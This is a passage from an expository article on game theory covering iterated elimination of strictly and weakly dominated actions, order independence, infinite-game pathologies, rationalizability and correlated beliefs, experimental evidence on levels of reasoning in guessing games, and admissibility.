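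For the other direction, let $\pi$ be a correlated equilibrium of $Y$. In $X$, players can also depart to the removed actions. Suppose that departing to a removed action $d_i$ were profitable after some recommendation. Some mixture of actions in $Y$ dominates $d_i$, so departing to that mixture would be even more profitable, and so would departing to at least one of its actions. This contradicts the assumption that $\pi$ is a correlated equilibrium of $Y$. A step therefore leaves the set of correlated equilibria unchanged, and one can find all Nash and correlated equilibria of a finite game by searching only what remains after elimination. If only one profile remains, it is the game's only Nash equilibrium and its only correlated equilibrium.

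The survivors can still include many actions that no equilibrium uses. An exercise by Osborne and Rubinstein contains this game:

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0, 7 | 2, 5 | 7, 0 |
| M | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | 5, 2 |
| B | 7, 0 | 2, 5 | 0, 7 |

Every action is the best response to some action of the other player, so nothing is dominated and all nine profiles survive. Yet (M, C) is the only equilibrium, even with a mediator. For Row to follow a recommendation of T rather than switch to M, the distribution must satisfy

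$$2\,\pi(T,R) \ge 5\,\pi(T,L) + \pi(T,C),$$

which makes $\pi(T,R)$ at least 2.5 times $\pi(T,L)$. In the same way, Column's willingness to follow L rather than play C makes $\pi(T,L)$ at least 2.5 times $\pi(B,L)$. Continuing around the corners, $\pi(B,L)$ is at least 2.5 times $\pi(B,R)$, which is at least 2.5 times $\pi(T,R)$. All four probabilities must therefore be zero, and the inequalities then force every other profile except (M, C) to zero as well.

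### What finiteness contributes

If a player names a whole number and receives that number as the payoff, nested removal can leave nothing or any single number, depending on which numbers are removed first. Removing the smallest remaining even number at each step never finishes, and leaves all the odd numbers in the limit. The proof fails because it requires an undominated dominator, and here every dominator is itself dominated. The result about equilibria also fails, because naming 7 is an equilibrium of the game in which 7 is the only action, but the original game has no equilibrium.

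The same thing happens even when payoffs are bounded. Suppose the player chooses a number strictly between 0 and 1. Every such number has a larger one above it. Adding 1 to the available choices restores a unique result, because 1 dominates every other choice and so is never eliminated.

*Existence and Uniqueness of Maximal Reductions Under Iterated Strict Dominance* (Dufwenberg and Stegeman, 2002) studies these failures systematically and gives conditions that exclude them. The order doesn't matter if action sets are compact and each player's payoff is upper semicontinuous in that player's own action. If payoffs are continuous in all actions, a unique and nonempty final set also exists. Compactness and upper semicontinuity ensure that every dominated action is dominated by some undominated action. Suppose $b_i$ dominates $a_i$. The actions that do at least as well as $b_i$ against every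 remaining profile of the others form a compact set, so for any fixed remaining profile, one of these actions earns the most against it. That action dominates $a_i$, and nothing dominates it, since a dominator would belong to the same set and earn more against the fixed profile.

Infinite games can also require elimination to continue after infinitely many rounds. In one of Dufwenberg and Stegeman's examples, two firms choose quantities $q_1$ and $q_2$ between 0 and 1, and firm $i$ earns $q_i(1 - q_1 - q_2)$. The first rounds leave the quantities from 0 to ½, then ¼ to ½, then ¼ to ⅜. The intervals shrink towards ⅓, but each still contains other quantities. A third player bets on the result. One bet pays more if both firms choose exactly ⅓, and the other pays more in every other case. Neither bet is dominated after any finite number of rounds, so a procedure that stops after the first infinite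 sequence of rounds never removes the losing bet.

### Letting removed actions dominate

Chen, Long and Luo (2007), in *Iterated Strict Dominance in General Games*, propose a definition that gives a unique result in every game, finite or infinite. It allows as many rounds as necessary, even uncountably many, and uses the universal test, under which removed actions can still dominate. In the game with the bets, it leaves only the game's unique Nash equilibrium, in which both firms choose ⅓ and the third player bets on that.

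Their proof of uniqueness is shorter than the one for nested removal. Under the universal test, every final set is self-supporting because none of a player's original actions dominates any of that player's actions in the set. Removals can never take an action out of a self-supporting set, for the same reason that $S$ contains all such sets in a finite game. Any two final sets therefore contain each other, so they are equal.

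The final set can be empty, as it is when a player names a number. Every Nash equilibrium survives elimination, so an empty set means that the game has none. The definition can still leave spurious equilibria. In an example by Chen and colleagues, two players choose numbers from 0 to 1. If both choose at least ½, each gets 1. A player who chooses $x$ below ½ gets $1 + x$ if the other's number lies strictly between ⅔ and ⅚. In all other cases, players get their own number. Every choice below ½ is dominated by a slightly larger one, so elimination leaves the numbers from ½ to 1. Both players always get 1 in the reduced game, so every remaining profile is an equilibrium of it. But in the original game, a player whose opponent chooses 0.7 can get 1.4 by choosing 0.4.

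Against 0.7 that player has no best response, since 0.49 is better than 0.4, 0.499 is better still, and ½ gives a payoff of only 1. Chen and colleagues prove that, under their definition, a spurious equilibrium appears exactly when some player has no best response in the original game to what the others do at an equilibrium of the reduced game. Qian and Qu (2025), in *Pathologies of iterated strict dominance revisited*, instead restrict the dominance relation. Their bounded version of elimination reduces the problem of spurious equilibria but doesn't address order dependence.

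Crescenzi shows that the simpler nested version isn't safe even when its result doesn't depend on the order. In his example, Row chooses from 0, ⅔, ⅘ and so on, or 1, while Column chooses from ½, ¾, ⅚ and so on, or 1. Both players get the smaller of the two chosen numbers, except that both get 0 if both choose 1. At first only Row's 0 is dominated. Once it is removed, only Column's ½ is dominated, then only Row's ⅔, and so on. Only one order is possible, and after infinitely many steps only (1, 1) remains. Nested removal stops there because neither player has another action left. Yet each player gets 0 at (1, 1), and Row could get ⅔ by switching to ⅔, which was removed earlier. The universal version therefore removes both 1s and leaves nothing.

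For dominance by actions, Crescenzi also gives a necessary and sufficient condition for the two versions to have the same final sets. In every final set of nested removal, whenever one of a player's original actions dominates a remaining action, some undominated original action must also dominate it. This condition fails at (1, 1), because ⅔ dominates Row's 1, but ⅘ dominates ⅔, and so on without end.

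## What players must believe about each other, and how far people reason

A player is rational if their action is a best response to their belief about the others' actions. No strictly dominated action is a best response, so a rational player's action survives the first round of elimination. If the player is also certain that the others are rational, they assign positive probability only to actions that survived the first round, so their own action survives the second. For the third round, the player must also be certain that the others are certain that everyone is rational. Each later round adds another such layer of certainty. This reasoning assumes that the players know the whole payoff matrix.

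### One order of belief for each round

Here again is the game that elimination solved in four rounds, with the variable payoff set to 0:

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 2, 1 | 3, 2 | 0, 1 |
| M | 3, 1 | 2, 2 | 1, 0 |
| B | 1, 3 | 1, 1 | 4, 0 |

Column only has to be rational to avoid R. Row avoids B if Row is rational and believes that Column is. Column avoids L if Column is rational and expects Row to avoid B, which means believing that Row is rational and that Row believes Column is rational. To avoid M, Row must be rational and expect Column to avoid L, which means believing that Column is rational and holds those two beliefs about Row. So the prediction (T, C) requires Column to be rational and hold two orders of belief, and Row to be rational and hold three.

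These players do not need certainty. B is a best response for Row only if R has a probability of at least 0.3. (With L at 0.2, C at 0.5 and R at 0.3, all three rows have an expected payoff of 1.9.) L is a best response for Column only if B has a probability of at least one third. T gives Row a higher expected payoff than M whenever C is more likely than L and R together. Because the inequalities are strict, near-certainty has the same effect as certainty in any finite game, though how near it must be depends on the payoffs.

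Echenique and Friedenberg summarise results from the late 1980s showing that an action in a finite game survives $m$ rounds if and only if it is consistent with rationality and $(m-1)$th-order belief in rationality. Common belief in rationality means that the belief holds at every order, and the actions consistent with it are those in $S$, the serially undominated set. These beliefs can be false. For example, Row may play T after a long chain of reasoning about Column when Column is in fact choosing at random.

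### An undominated action always has a belief behind it

To prove the "if and only if", we also need the converse of the argument that dominated actions are never best responses. The following lemma covers both directions. In a finite game, an action is a best response to some belief exactly when no mixed strategy strictly dominates it.

Suppose Row's first action gives Row a payoff of 5 against Column's first action and 0 against Column's second. Row's second action gives 0 and 2, and Row's third gives $c$ against either. Playing the first action with probability $\tfrac27$ and the second with probability $\tfrac57$ gives an expected payoff of $\tfrac{10}{7}$, or about 1.43, whatever Column does. If $c = 1$, this mixture strictly dominates the third action, as does any mixture of the first two actions that gives the first a weight strictly between 0.2 and 0.5.

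If $c = 1.5$, no mixture of Row's first two actions strictly dominates the third. A mixture with weight $\lambda$ on the first action pays $5\lambda$ in the first column and $2 - 2\lambda$ in the second, so to beat 1.5 in both, $\lambda$ would have to be above 0.3 and below 0.25. Any belief that gives Column's first action a probability from 0.25 to 0.3 justifies the third action. At $\tfrac27$, for example, Row's first two actions each have an expected payoff of $\tfrac{10}{7}$, which is less than the 1.5 from the third.

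The same number, $\tfrac{10}{7}$, separates the two cases. It is the most that a mixture of the first two actions can guarantee, and also the least that the better of those two actions can be expected to earn under any belief. (The weights $\tfrac27$ and $\tfrac57$ appear in both calculations only because this particular table is symmetric.)

For the general proof, fix the action $a_i$ and number the others' action profiles from 1 to $k$. The advantages of a mixture $x_i$ over $a_i$ against these profiles form a point in $k$-dimensional space. Let $V$ be the set of all such points. $V$ is convex, because averaging two mixtures averages their advantages. The set $P$ of points whose coordinates are all positive is also convex. A mixture strictly dominates $a_i$ exactly when its point lies in $P$.

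Suppose no mixture does. Then $V$ and $P$ are disjoint convex sets, and the separating hyperplane theorem gives weights $w_1, \dots, w_k$, not all zero, such that

$$\sum_m w_m v_m \le \sum_m w_m p_m \quad \text{for all } v \in V,\ p \in P.$$

No weight can be negative, since increasing the matching coordinate of $p$ would then push the right-hand side below any bound. Points of $P$ can lie as close to zero as we like, so the left-hand side is at most 0 for every $v$ in $V$. Dividing the weights by their sum gives a probability distribution over the others' profiles. Under that belief no mixture has a positive expected advantage over $a_i$, so $a_i$ is a best response.

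This proof shows that a belief exists without constructing it. The lemma also implies that if no belief justifies an action, some mixture strictly dominates it, even if we haven't constructed that mixture. Osborne and Rubinstein use the traveller's dilemma as an example. Two players each name a whole number from 180 to 300. In a common version, both receive the lower number if they name different numbers, plus 5 for the player who named it and minus 5 for the other. If they name the same number, both receive that number. If $K$ is the highest number that a player thinks the opponent might name, then $K-1$ is better than $K$ or anything above it (when $K$ is 180, the best answer is 180 itself). No belief can therefore justify naming 300, so by the lemma some mixture strictly dominates it.

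No single number strictly dominates 300. Against an opponent who names 180, every number above 180 pays 175, so the numbers between 180 and 300 do no better than 300. Naming 180 does better against that opponent, but against one who names 300 it pays only 185, while 300 pays 300. The mixture that dominates 300 puts most of its weight on 299, much less on 298, less again on 297, and so on down to 180. Once 300 is eliminated, the same argument eliminates 299. Elimination takes 120 rounds and leaves only 180. The game is a good example of how demanding the later orders of belief can be for people.

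### Rationalizable actions

In July 1984 *Econometrica* published two papers that began with beliefs instead of dominance. Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, independently asked what one can infer about play from the players' rationality and information alone. Bernheim assumed that players treat the others' choices as uncertain events, and that it is common knowledge that everyone maximises expected payoff given some probabilities for those events. An action is then rationalizable if a player can justify it by a belief about the opponent's actions, justify each action that the belief allows by a belief of the opponent's, and so on without end.

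A single condition can replace the endless chain. Suppose each player $i$ has a set of actions $Z_i$, and every action in $Z_i$ is a best response, among all of player $i$'s original actions, to some belief that gives probability only to the others' actions in $Z_{-i}$. Then every action in these sets is rationalizable, because the beliefs that justify it involve only actions that are justified in the same way.

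The rationalizable actions are exactly those that survive iterated strict dominance. To prove this, we apply the lemma to the table that contains all of player $i$'s actions but only the others' actions in $Z_{-i}$. An action in $Z_i$ is a best response there to some belief exactly when no mixture over player $i$'s original actions strictly dominates it against $Z_{-i}$. So the sets that justify themselves by beliefs are exactly the self-supporting sets of the elimination procedure. $S$ is the largest self-supporting set, so it consists of the rationalizable actions. Some courses have dropped the distinction, and MIT OpenCourseWare's *Rationalizability* defines a strategy as rationalizable if and only if it survives iterated strict dominance.

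### Bernheim's game

Bernheim illustrated the idea with a game in which equilibrium and rationalizability differ sharply. Osborne and Rubinstein set it as an exercise, and its upper left part is the 3×3 game whose only equilibrium, even with a mediator, is the middle profile:

| | $b_1$ | $b_2$ | $b_3$ | $b_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0, 7 | 2, 5 | 7, 0 | 0, 1 |
| $a_2$ | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | 5, 2 | 0, 1 |
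| $a_3$ | 7, 0 | 2, 5 | 0, 7 | 0, 1 |
| $a_4$ | 0, 0 | 0, −2 | 0, 0 | 10, −1 |

Column cannot justify $b_4$. Let $p$ be the probability that Column gives to $a_4$, so that $b_4$ has an expected payoff of $1 - 2p$. If $p$ is above one half, this is negative, so $b_3$ is better because it never yields less than 0. If $p$ is at most one half, $b_2$ is better because it yields at least $3(1-p) - 2p = 3 - 5p$, which exceeds $1 - 2p$ whenever $p$ is below two thirds. The better alternative depends on the belief, and no single action strictly dominates $b_4$. But *Solution of Problem Set 5*, written for that exercise, states that mixing $b_1$, $b_2$ and $b_3$ with equal probabilities does. The mixture yields 4, $\tfrac73$, 4 and $-\tfrac23$ against Row's four actions, while $b_4$ yields 1, 1, 1 and −1.

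Once $b_4$ is removed, $a_4$ always gives Row 0 and $a_2$ gives at least 3, so the second round removes $a_4$. No other action can be eliminated, so three survive for each player. If we had eliminated only actions dominated by another pure action, all sixteen profiles would have survived, because $b_4$ would have remained and $a_4$ is Row's best response to it.

The survivors at the corners justify each other in a cycle. Row plays $a_1$ expecting $b_3$. Column would play $b_3$ expecting $a_3$, Row would play $a_3$ expecting $b_1$, and Column would play $b_1$ expecting $a_1$, which completes the cycle. At every level, a player expects an action that the other player, one level up, does not intend to take. Still, each player's reasoning is consistent, both internally and with what the players know about the game. The equilibrium ($a_2$, $b_2$) needs only a short chain, in which each player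 expects what the other plans to do.

Bernheim thought the corners, each player's first and third actions, were reasonable choices. If both players keep to them and are equally good at outguessing each other, each gets 3.5 on average, compared with 3 in the equilibrium. This argument is weaker than it looks because if Row thinks $b_1$ and $b_3$ are equally likely, $a_1$ and $a_3$ each have an expected payoff of 3.5, but $a_2$ gives 5 for certain. Row can rationally choose a corner only by believing that Column is more likely to choose one corner than the other. Choosing $a_1$ can therefore be rational, but the players can't both believe that the other's corners are equally likely, as the 3.5 average assumes, and still rationally choose corners themselves.

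Bernheim's broader case against assuming equilibrium is independent of that calculation. In a game played once, no process moves the players towards an equilibrium. Repetition doesn't change this, because the repeated game is itself a larger game in which the players choose plans without knowing each other's plans. Equilibrium then depends on the players' expectations happening to agree. They sometimes do, as when the players have agreed beforehand on an equilibrium that nobody wants to leave. Bernheim's counterexample comes from Thomas Schelling's puzzle about two people who must meet in New York without having arranged a place. Natives go to Grand Central Station and tourists go to the Empire State Building, but a native who has to meet a tourist has no obvious place to go when each knows what the other is.

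The Battle of the Sexes, a smaller game, raises the same problem. Suppose an observer sees each player at their own favourite place. Hammond (1991), in *Aspects of Rationalizable Behaviour*, asks whether they were following the mixed equilibrium and were unlucky, or whether each hoped for a different equilibrium. Both are possible, and since every action in this game is rationalizable, the second explanation doesn't require either player to be irrational. But this also means that rationalizability predicts nothing about where the players will go. Bernheim conceded that having too many rationalizable strategies is a severe problem for a predictive theory.

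### Why three players need correlated beliefs

The lemma produces a belief that is a distribution over the others' joint profiles. With one opponent, this is a distribution over that opponent's actions. With two or more, the proof doesn't guarantee that the belief treats their choices as independent, and an undominated action is sometimes not a best response to any belief that does.

*Problem Set 2* (2003), from a game theory course at New York University, has a compact example. Player 1 chooses $a$, $b$ or $c$, player 2 chooses L or R, and player 3 chooses one of two matrices, here called A and B. Player 1's payoffs are these:

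| | L, A | R, A | L, B | R, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| $b$ | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| $c$ | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If player 1 thinks that (L, A) and (R, B) each have probability one half, $b$ has an expected payoff of 3, and $a$ and $c$ each have 2. So $b$ is a best response and no mixture strictly dominates it.

Now suppose player 1 must treat the other two players' choices as independent, with L at probability $p$ and A at probability $q$. Write $x = pq$ for the probability of (L, A) and $y = (1-p)(1-q)$ for that of (R, B). Then $b$ has an expected payoff of $3x + 3y$ and $a$ has $4 - 4y$, so $b$ can match $a$ only if $3x + 7y \ge 4$. Because $x + y$ is at most 1, this requires $y \ge \tfrac14$. Likewise, $b$ can match $c$ only if $x \ge \tfrac14$. But $xy = p(1-p)\,q(1-q)$, which is at most $\tfrac1{16}$, so $x$ and $y$ would both have to be exactly $\tfrac14$. Then $3x +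 7y$ would be 2.5, which is less than 4, so no independent belief makes $b$ a best response.

To turn this into a full game, let players 2 and 3 each get 1 at (L, A) and (R, B) and 0 otherwise. Either action can then be best for each of them, depending on what they expect the other to do, and iterated strict dominance removes nothing. Independent rationalizability removes $b$. Player 1 also never plays $b$ in a Nash equilibrium, where players randomise independently. But there is a correlated equilibrium in which player 1 always plays $b$. A mediator tosses a coin and tells players 2 and 3 to play either L and A or R and B.

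Bernheim excluded correlated beliefs, arguing that the choices of two players who can't communicate are by definition independent events, but he added that this restriction could easily be relaxed. It changes nothing with two players, but with three or more it can leave a smaller set than $S$. Hammond argues for relaxing it. It would be odd for players to think that their own choice is correlated with the others', but quite reasonable to think that the others' choices are correlated with each other. For example, a visitor who doesn't know which side of the road a country drives on may still be sure that any two local drivers keep to the same side. The drivers choose separately, and the correlation exists only in the visitor's uncertainty about a habit they share. I don't think Bernheim's argument answers this, because it concerns how the choices come about, not what a third person knows about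 them.

Authors therefore mean different things by "rationalizable". Apt, in *Order Independence and Rationalizability*, lists three kinds of belief in the literature: certainty about one profile of the others' actions, independent probabilities for each opponent, and any distribution over joint profiles. Only the last always leaves $S$. In finite games the order of removal makes no difference under any of the three. (Bernheim remarks in a footnote that the order in which one deletes dominated strategies matters with more than two players. For strict dominance in finite games this is a mistake, since the proof of order independence works for any number of players.)

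### Guessing games

Bernheim doubted that people check their beliefs through many levels, and experimenters have since tried to measure how many levels people use. In the best-known experiment, reported in Nagel's *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (1995), groups of 15 to 18 people played a game four times. Each person chose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever came closest to a fixed fraction of the group's average won a prize. The average first guess was about 37 when the fraction was two thirds and about 27 when it was one half, though everyone would have chosen 0 if they had all reasoned without limit.

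How this relates to strict dominance depends on the prize rule, and popular accounts often get it wrong. Suppose players choose whole numbers from 1 to 100, the target is two thirds of the average, and the closest players share the prize. The target can't exceed 66⅔, so 67 never does worse than 80 and sometimes does better. But both guesses earn nothing when another player is closer to the target, so 67 dominates 80 only weakly. No mixture strictly dominates 80 either, because 80 wins the whole prize if everyone else chooses 81.

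Only 100 is strictly dominated at first. It can win only in a tie with another player's 100, and 99 would then win outright. Against any other combination of guesses, 100 wins nothing, while some lower number would win at least a share. A suitable mixture of lower numbers therefore always does better than 100. Once 100 is gone, the same argument applies to 99, so strict elimination removes one number per round and takes 99 rounds to reach 1. A guess of 37 survives 63 of them. Eliminating weakly dominated guesses is much faster, cutting the highest remaining guess by about a third each round, to roughly 67, 44, 30 and 20. If the rules instead paid each player more for being closer to the target, regardless of how close the others were, these faster cuts would also be strict, since 66⅔ would strictly dominate every higher guess.

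So Nagel's average of 37 survives two rounds of weak elimination but not the third. About a tenth of the first guesses in the two-thirds game were above 67, and the first round eliminates those. But a player whose guess survives two rounds may not have reasoned through both. Someone who expects the others to guess at random, with an average of 50, will choose 33 without assuming that anyone else is rational. In a contest run by the Danish newspaper *Politiken* in 2005, with 19,196 entrants and a prize of 5,000 kroner, the average was again about 33. Many people chose 33.3, a smaller but noticeable group chose 22.2 (two thirds of 33.3), and a few chose numbers close to 100.

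In the two-player game, a player can choose well without any beliefs about the opponent. Two thirds of the average lies below the midpoint between the two guesses, so the lower guess wins and 0 is at least as good as any other number, whatever the opponent does. But Grosskopf and Nagel found in 2001 that most people did not choose 0 the first time they played. Some of the high guesses in larger groups must therefore come from people who haven't worked out the game, rather than from doubts about their opponents.

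### Separating the orders of rationality

Terri Kneeland's *Identifying Higher-Order Rationality* (2015) uses games designed to tell these explanations apart. Four players sit in a ring, and each player's payoff depends only on their own action and the next player's, where player 1 follows player 4. The game has two versions that differ only in player 4's payoffs, and player 4 has a different strictly dominant action in each.

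A rational person in position 4 switches actions between the versions. A person in position 3 has the same payoffs in both, so the only reason to switch is that they expect player 4 to respond to the change. Switching in position 2 requires believing that player 3 is rational and believes player 4 is rational, and switching in position 1 requires one more order of belief. Each subject played all four positions in both versions. Kneeland assumed that people who lack the necessary order of belief ignore the change in player 4's payoffs and choose the same action twice. This assumption is much weaker than specifying what an unsophisticated player would guess.

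Of Kneeland's subjects, 93 percent were rational, 71 percent were also confident that others were rational, 44 percent held the next order of belief as well, and 22 percent held at least one more. These levels correspond to actions that survive one, two, three and four rounds of elimination. If the figures carried over to the T, M and B game, 22 percent of Row players would have the beliefs that force T and 44 percent of Column players would have those that force C, so both would hold in about one randomly matched pair in ten. More pairs might reach (T, C), since people can choose these actions for other reasons.

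A game built to test one theory may be unusual. Fudenberg and Liang (2019) avoided this by having people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, play 200 two-player 3×3 games with random payoffs. Alon, Rudov and Yariv (2021), in *Dominance Solvability in Random Games*, sorted those games by how many rounds the row player needs to find the equilibrium action, counting only dominance by actions. Row players mostly chose that action when one or two rounds were enough. They chose it significantly less often when they needed three or more, or when elimination didn't solve the game and it had a single equilibrium, in actions.

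The good results at one round are weak evidence that people reason about their opponents, because a person who treats the opponent's actions as equally likely also never picks a strictly dominated action and always picks a dominant one. The fall at three rounds is more informative, and it agrees with Kneeland's figures, in which the share of people still following the reasoning drops below half at the same point. Alon and colleagues also cite evidence that people find dominance by a mixture far harder to spot than dominance by a single action. In Bernheim's game, where only a mixture removes $b_4$, people would probably struggle with even the first step.

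Stopping early can also be the right choice. If the others' guesses average 37, the winning number is near 25, and a person who reasons all the way to 0 loses. Agranov, Potamites, Schotter and Tergiman (2012) varied what people expected of their opponents in a guessing game and found that guesses changed with those expectations. The observed number of steps therefore depends on both a person's ability and their beliefs about others, so a low number does not prove low ability.

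For economists who design rules for auctions or public decisions, the distinction matters less than the number. Some of their schemes reach the desired outcome only through many rounds of strict elimination. Sefton and Yavaş tested a game of this type in 1996 and found that its unique solution was not the most common outcome. Abreu and Matsushima had already replied to critics who raised this problem in 1992, saying that agents "can simply be educated about how the mechanism is solved" (quoted in Alon and colleagues). Teaching may help with the arithmetic, but a player who understands the solution still needs a reason to think that the others understand it too and expect the same of everyone else.

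## Removing weakly dominated actions

Weak dominance can remove far more than strict dominance in games with many ties, such as the guessing game or voting. But the result can depend on the order of removal, as in this game:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| M | 1, 1 | 2, 1 |
| T | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| B | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

M weakly dominates both T and B. It ties with T against L and does better than T against R. It ties with B against R and does better than B against L. Column has no dominated action at first, because L is better against T and R is better against B.

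If we remove T first, R weakly dominates L, because T was the only row where L did better. Removing L then leaves M and B against R, and the payoffs are (2, 1) in both cells. If we remove B first instead, L weakly dominates R, and removing R leaves T and M against L, where the payoffs are (1, 1) in both cells. Row's payoff therefore depends on the order of removal.

The first order leaves B in the game even though M dominated it at the start. M did better than B only against L, so once L is gone the two actions tie and B is safe. This can't happen under strict dominance in a finite game, where a dominated action stays dominated. (Because the order matters, it can also be computationally hard to find out whether any order removes a given action.)

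### Lost equilibria

Weak elimination can remove a Nash equilibrium, which strict elimination never does. Apt adds a third action, E, to Matching Pennies and gives both players −1 whenever either chooses it. If both choose E, neither gains by switching alone, so (E, E) is an equilibrium, and it is the only pure-strategy one. But for Row, heads is never worse than E and is better when Column shows heads, so E is weakly dominated. E is also weakly dominated for Column. Removing E for both players leaves ordinary Matching Pennies, whose only equilibrium is mixed.

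At least one equilibrium of a finite game always survives when we remove weakly dominated actions. The reduced game has an equilibrium by Nash's theorem, and every equilibrium of the reduced game is also an equilibrium of the original. Suppose a player at an equilibrium of the reduced game could gain by switching to a removed action $d$. When we removed $d$, some strategy did at least as well as $d$ against every profile the other players had left, including those they play at this equilibrium. If that strategy uses actions that were also removed, we can replace them with the strategies that dominated them until only surviving actions remain. The player could then also gain by switching within the reduced game, which is impossible at an equilibrium of that game.

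If removing weakly dominated actions eliminates a pure-strategy equilibrium, at least one player had another action that would have given the same payoff against the others' equilibrium actions. If a player's action is the only best response to what the others do, nothing can weakly dominate it while the others' actions remain. So an equilibrium in which every player would lose by switching survives any order of removal.

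### Removing everything in every round

The simplest way to avoid order dependence is to remove all players' weakly dominated actions at once in every round, including those dominated only by mixtures. Much of the literature calls an action "admissible" if nothing weakly dominates it, and calls the actions that survive this procedure "iteratively admissible". Because the order is fixed, the result is unique, and in a finite game every player keeps at least one action. In the game above, the first round removes T and B. Column then gets 1 from either action against M, so the procedure stops with both (M, L) and (M, R), and Row could get either 1 or 2.

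This makes the result unique by convention, without showing that other orders agree with it. It can also stop earlier than a slower order would, as another example from Apt shows, here with Row's payoffs doubled:

| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0, 1 | 2, 0 | 0, 0 |
| B | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 0 |

L weakly dominates M and R. If we remove both, Row gets 0 from both T and B, so (T, L) and (B, L) both remain. If we remove only R, T weakly dominates B because it does better against M, and removing B and M then leaves only (T, L). If we remove only M, B weakly dominates T because it does better against R, and removing T and R then leaves only (B, L). Column gets 1 in one of these last two cases and 0 in the other.

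### Ties that affect everyone

Marx and Swinkels looked instead for games in which the order does no harm. Their condition, published in 1997, concerns ties. Whenever a player gets the same payoff from two actions against some profile of the others, every other player must also be indifferent between those two outcomes:

$$u_i(a_i, a_{-i}) = u_i(b_i, a_{-i}) \;\Rightarrow\; u_j(a_i, a_{-i}) = u_j(b_i, a_{-i}) \text{ for every } j.$$

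In a finite game that satisfies this condition, all complete orders of weak elimination give equivalent results. The surviving sets may differ only in the names of actions and the number of duplicates, which are actions of one player that give every player the same payoffs whatever the other players do. The 3×2 game violates the condition. When Row plays M, Column is indifferent between L and R, getting 1 from each, but Row gets 1 from one and 2 from the other.

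Marx and Swinkels also defined a narrower test that works in any finite game. As Apt presents it, $b_i$ "nicely" weakly dominates $a_i$ if it weakly dominates $a_i$ and every tie between them for player $i$ is a tie for all players. In the 3×2 game, M nicely dominates both T and B. After we remove T, R weakly dominates L but not nicely, because their tie against M is not a tie for both players. L therefore stays. M still does better than B against L, so we can remove B as well. Both orders now end with M against L or R. However, the test leaves some weakly dominated actions in place.

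The condition on ties holds in any finite game tree where each player sees all earlier moves and gets a different payoff from every ending. Even in these games, different orders of removal can leave different plans. Apt and Simon's *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) illustrates this with a tree from Osborne and Rubinstein's textbook, and the following payoffs have the same effect. Player 1 can end the game at once, which gives both players 3, or continue. If player 1 continues, player 2 can stop with payoffs (1, 1) or pass the move back, and player 1 then chooses between (2, 0) and (0, 2). Because player 1 would choose (2, 0) at the last move, player 2 would stop, and player 1 therefore ends the game at once.

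A plan specifies what a player would do at every move, including moves that the plan itself prevents. Ending the game at once is better for player 1 than any plan to continue, so we may first remove player 1's plan of continuing and then choosing (2, 0). The only remaining plan that continues leads to (0, 2) if player 2 passes. Passing now weakly dominates stopping, so we can remove player 2's plan to stop, even though it belongs to the solution found by working backwards. We then remove player 1's other plan to continue. The game still ends immediately with 3 for each player, so the order of removal has affected only a choice that is never reached.

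### One weak round, then strict rounds

A third repair uses weak dominance only once. We remove all weakly dominated actions in a single round and then apply iterated strict dominance to what is left. The order of the later removals doesn't matter, because they are all strict, so the procedure has a unique result in every finite game. It often removes less than repeated weak elimination. Catonini and De Vito (2023), in *Cautious Belief and Iterated Admissibility*, discuss a version of the Battle of the Sexes in which Row can also take an outside option, U, that pays both players 2:

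| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| M | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| D | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |
| U | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

The first round removes only D, which U strictly dominates. L then ties with R against U and does better against M, so full weak elimination removes R. It then removes U, because M does better against L, and leaves only (M, L). Because of the tie, L doesn't strictly dominate R, so strict elimination removes nothing after the first round and the third repair leaves four profiles.

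In *Weak Dominance and Approximate Common Knowledge*, Börgers (1994) gives a reason for stopping there. He credits the procedure to a 1990 article by Dekel and Fudenberg. Suppose players maximise expected payoffs, give positive probability to every action of the others, and have approximate common knowledge of these facts. Börgers proves that the actions consistent with these assumptions are exactly those that survive one weak round followed by strict rounds. In the game above, Column might give U probability 0.97, M 0.02 and D 0.01. Column is then 99 percent sure that Row will avoid the dominated action, D, but R is still the best response, with an expected payoff of 1.97 against 1.96 for L. To rule out R, Column must also think M at least three times as likely as D, and near-certainty that Row is rational does not determine how likely M is relative to D.

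### Treating an action as both possible and impossible

Removing weakly dominated actions for more than one round needs a further justification. Pearce proved in 1984 that an action in a finite game is admissible, meaning not weakly dominated, exactly when it is a best response to some belief that gives positive probability to every profile of the other players' actions. A player who avoids weakly dominated actions therefore acts as if the opponents might do anything, but a player who repeats the test on the reduced game treats some of the opponents' actions as impossible.

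Samuelson (1991), in *Dominated Strategies and Common Knowledge*, showed that this tension can become a contradiction. One of the examples in that paper, published as an article the following year, has this form:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| B | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

T weakly dominates B, and once B is removed, L strictly dominates R, so iterated weak dominance leaves (T, L). However, T is better than B only against R. If Row is certain that Column will choose L, Row has no reason to avoid B. If Column knows this and considers B possible, R may be Column's best choice. Row then has a reason to avoid B again, so the reasoning is circular.

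To make this precise, Samuelson looked for a set of possible choices for each player that contains exactly the strategies that are not weakly dominated, given the other player's set. This game has no such pair of sets, even if players can be uncertain about each other's sets. Other games have more than one. If both players get 0 at (B, R) and 1 everywhere else, Row can have T and B while Column has only L, or Row can have only T while Column has L and R. In each case, the player with two possible choices is certain what the other will choose and so has no reason to be cautious. Iterated weak dominance leaves only T and L, which is not such a pair because if Row were certain of L, B would be acceptable again.

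Samuelson considered dropping the requirement that each set contain every undominated strategy. This would allow (T, L) as a solution in the first game, but something other than admissibility would then have to explain why Row avoids B. Samuelson kept the requirement because he wanted to study the consequences of admissibility alone.

### Beliefs in order of priority

Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler (2008), in *Admissibility in Games*, explain the removal of weakly dominated actions by giving each player a finite list of probability distributions in order of priority, $(\mu_0, \mu_1, \dots, \mu_{n-1})$, instead of a single distribution. The player compares two actions by their expected payoffs under $\mu_0$, turns to $\mu_1$ only if they tie, and so on. These lists are called lexicographic beliefs because dictionaries order words the same way, using later letters only to break ties.

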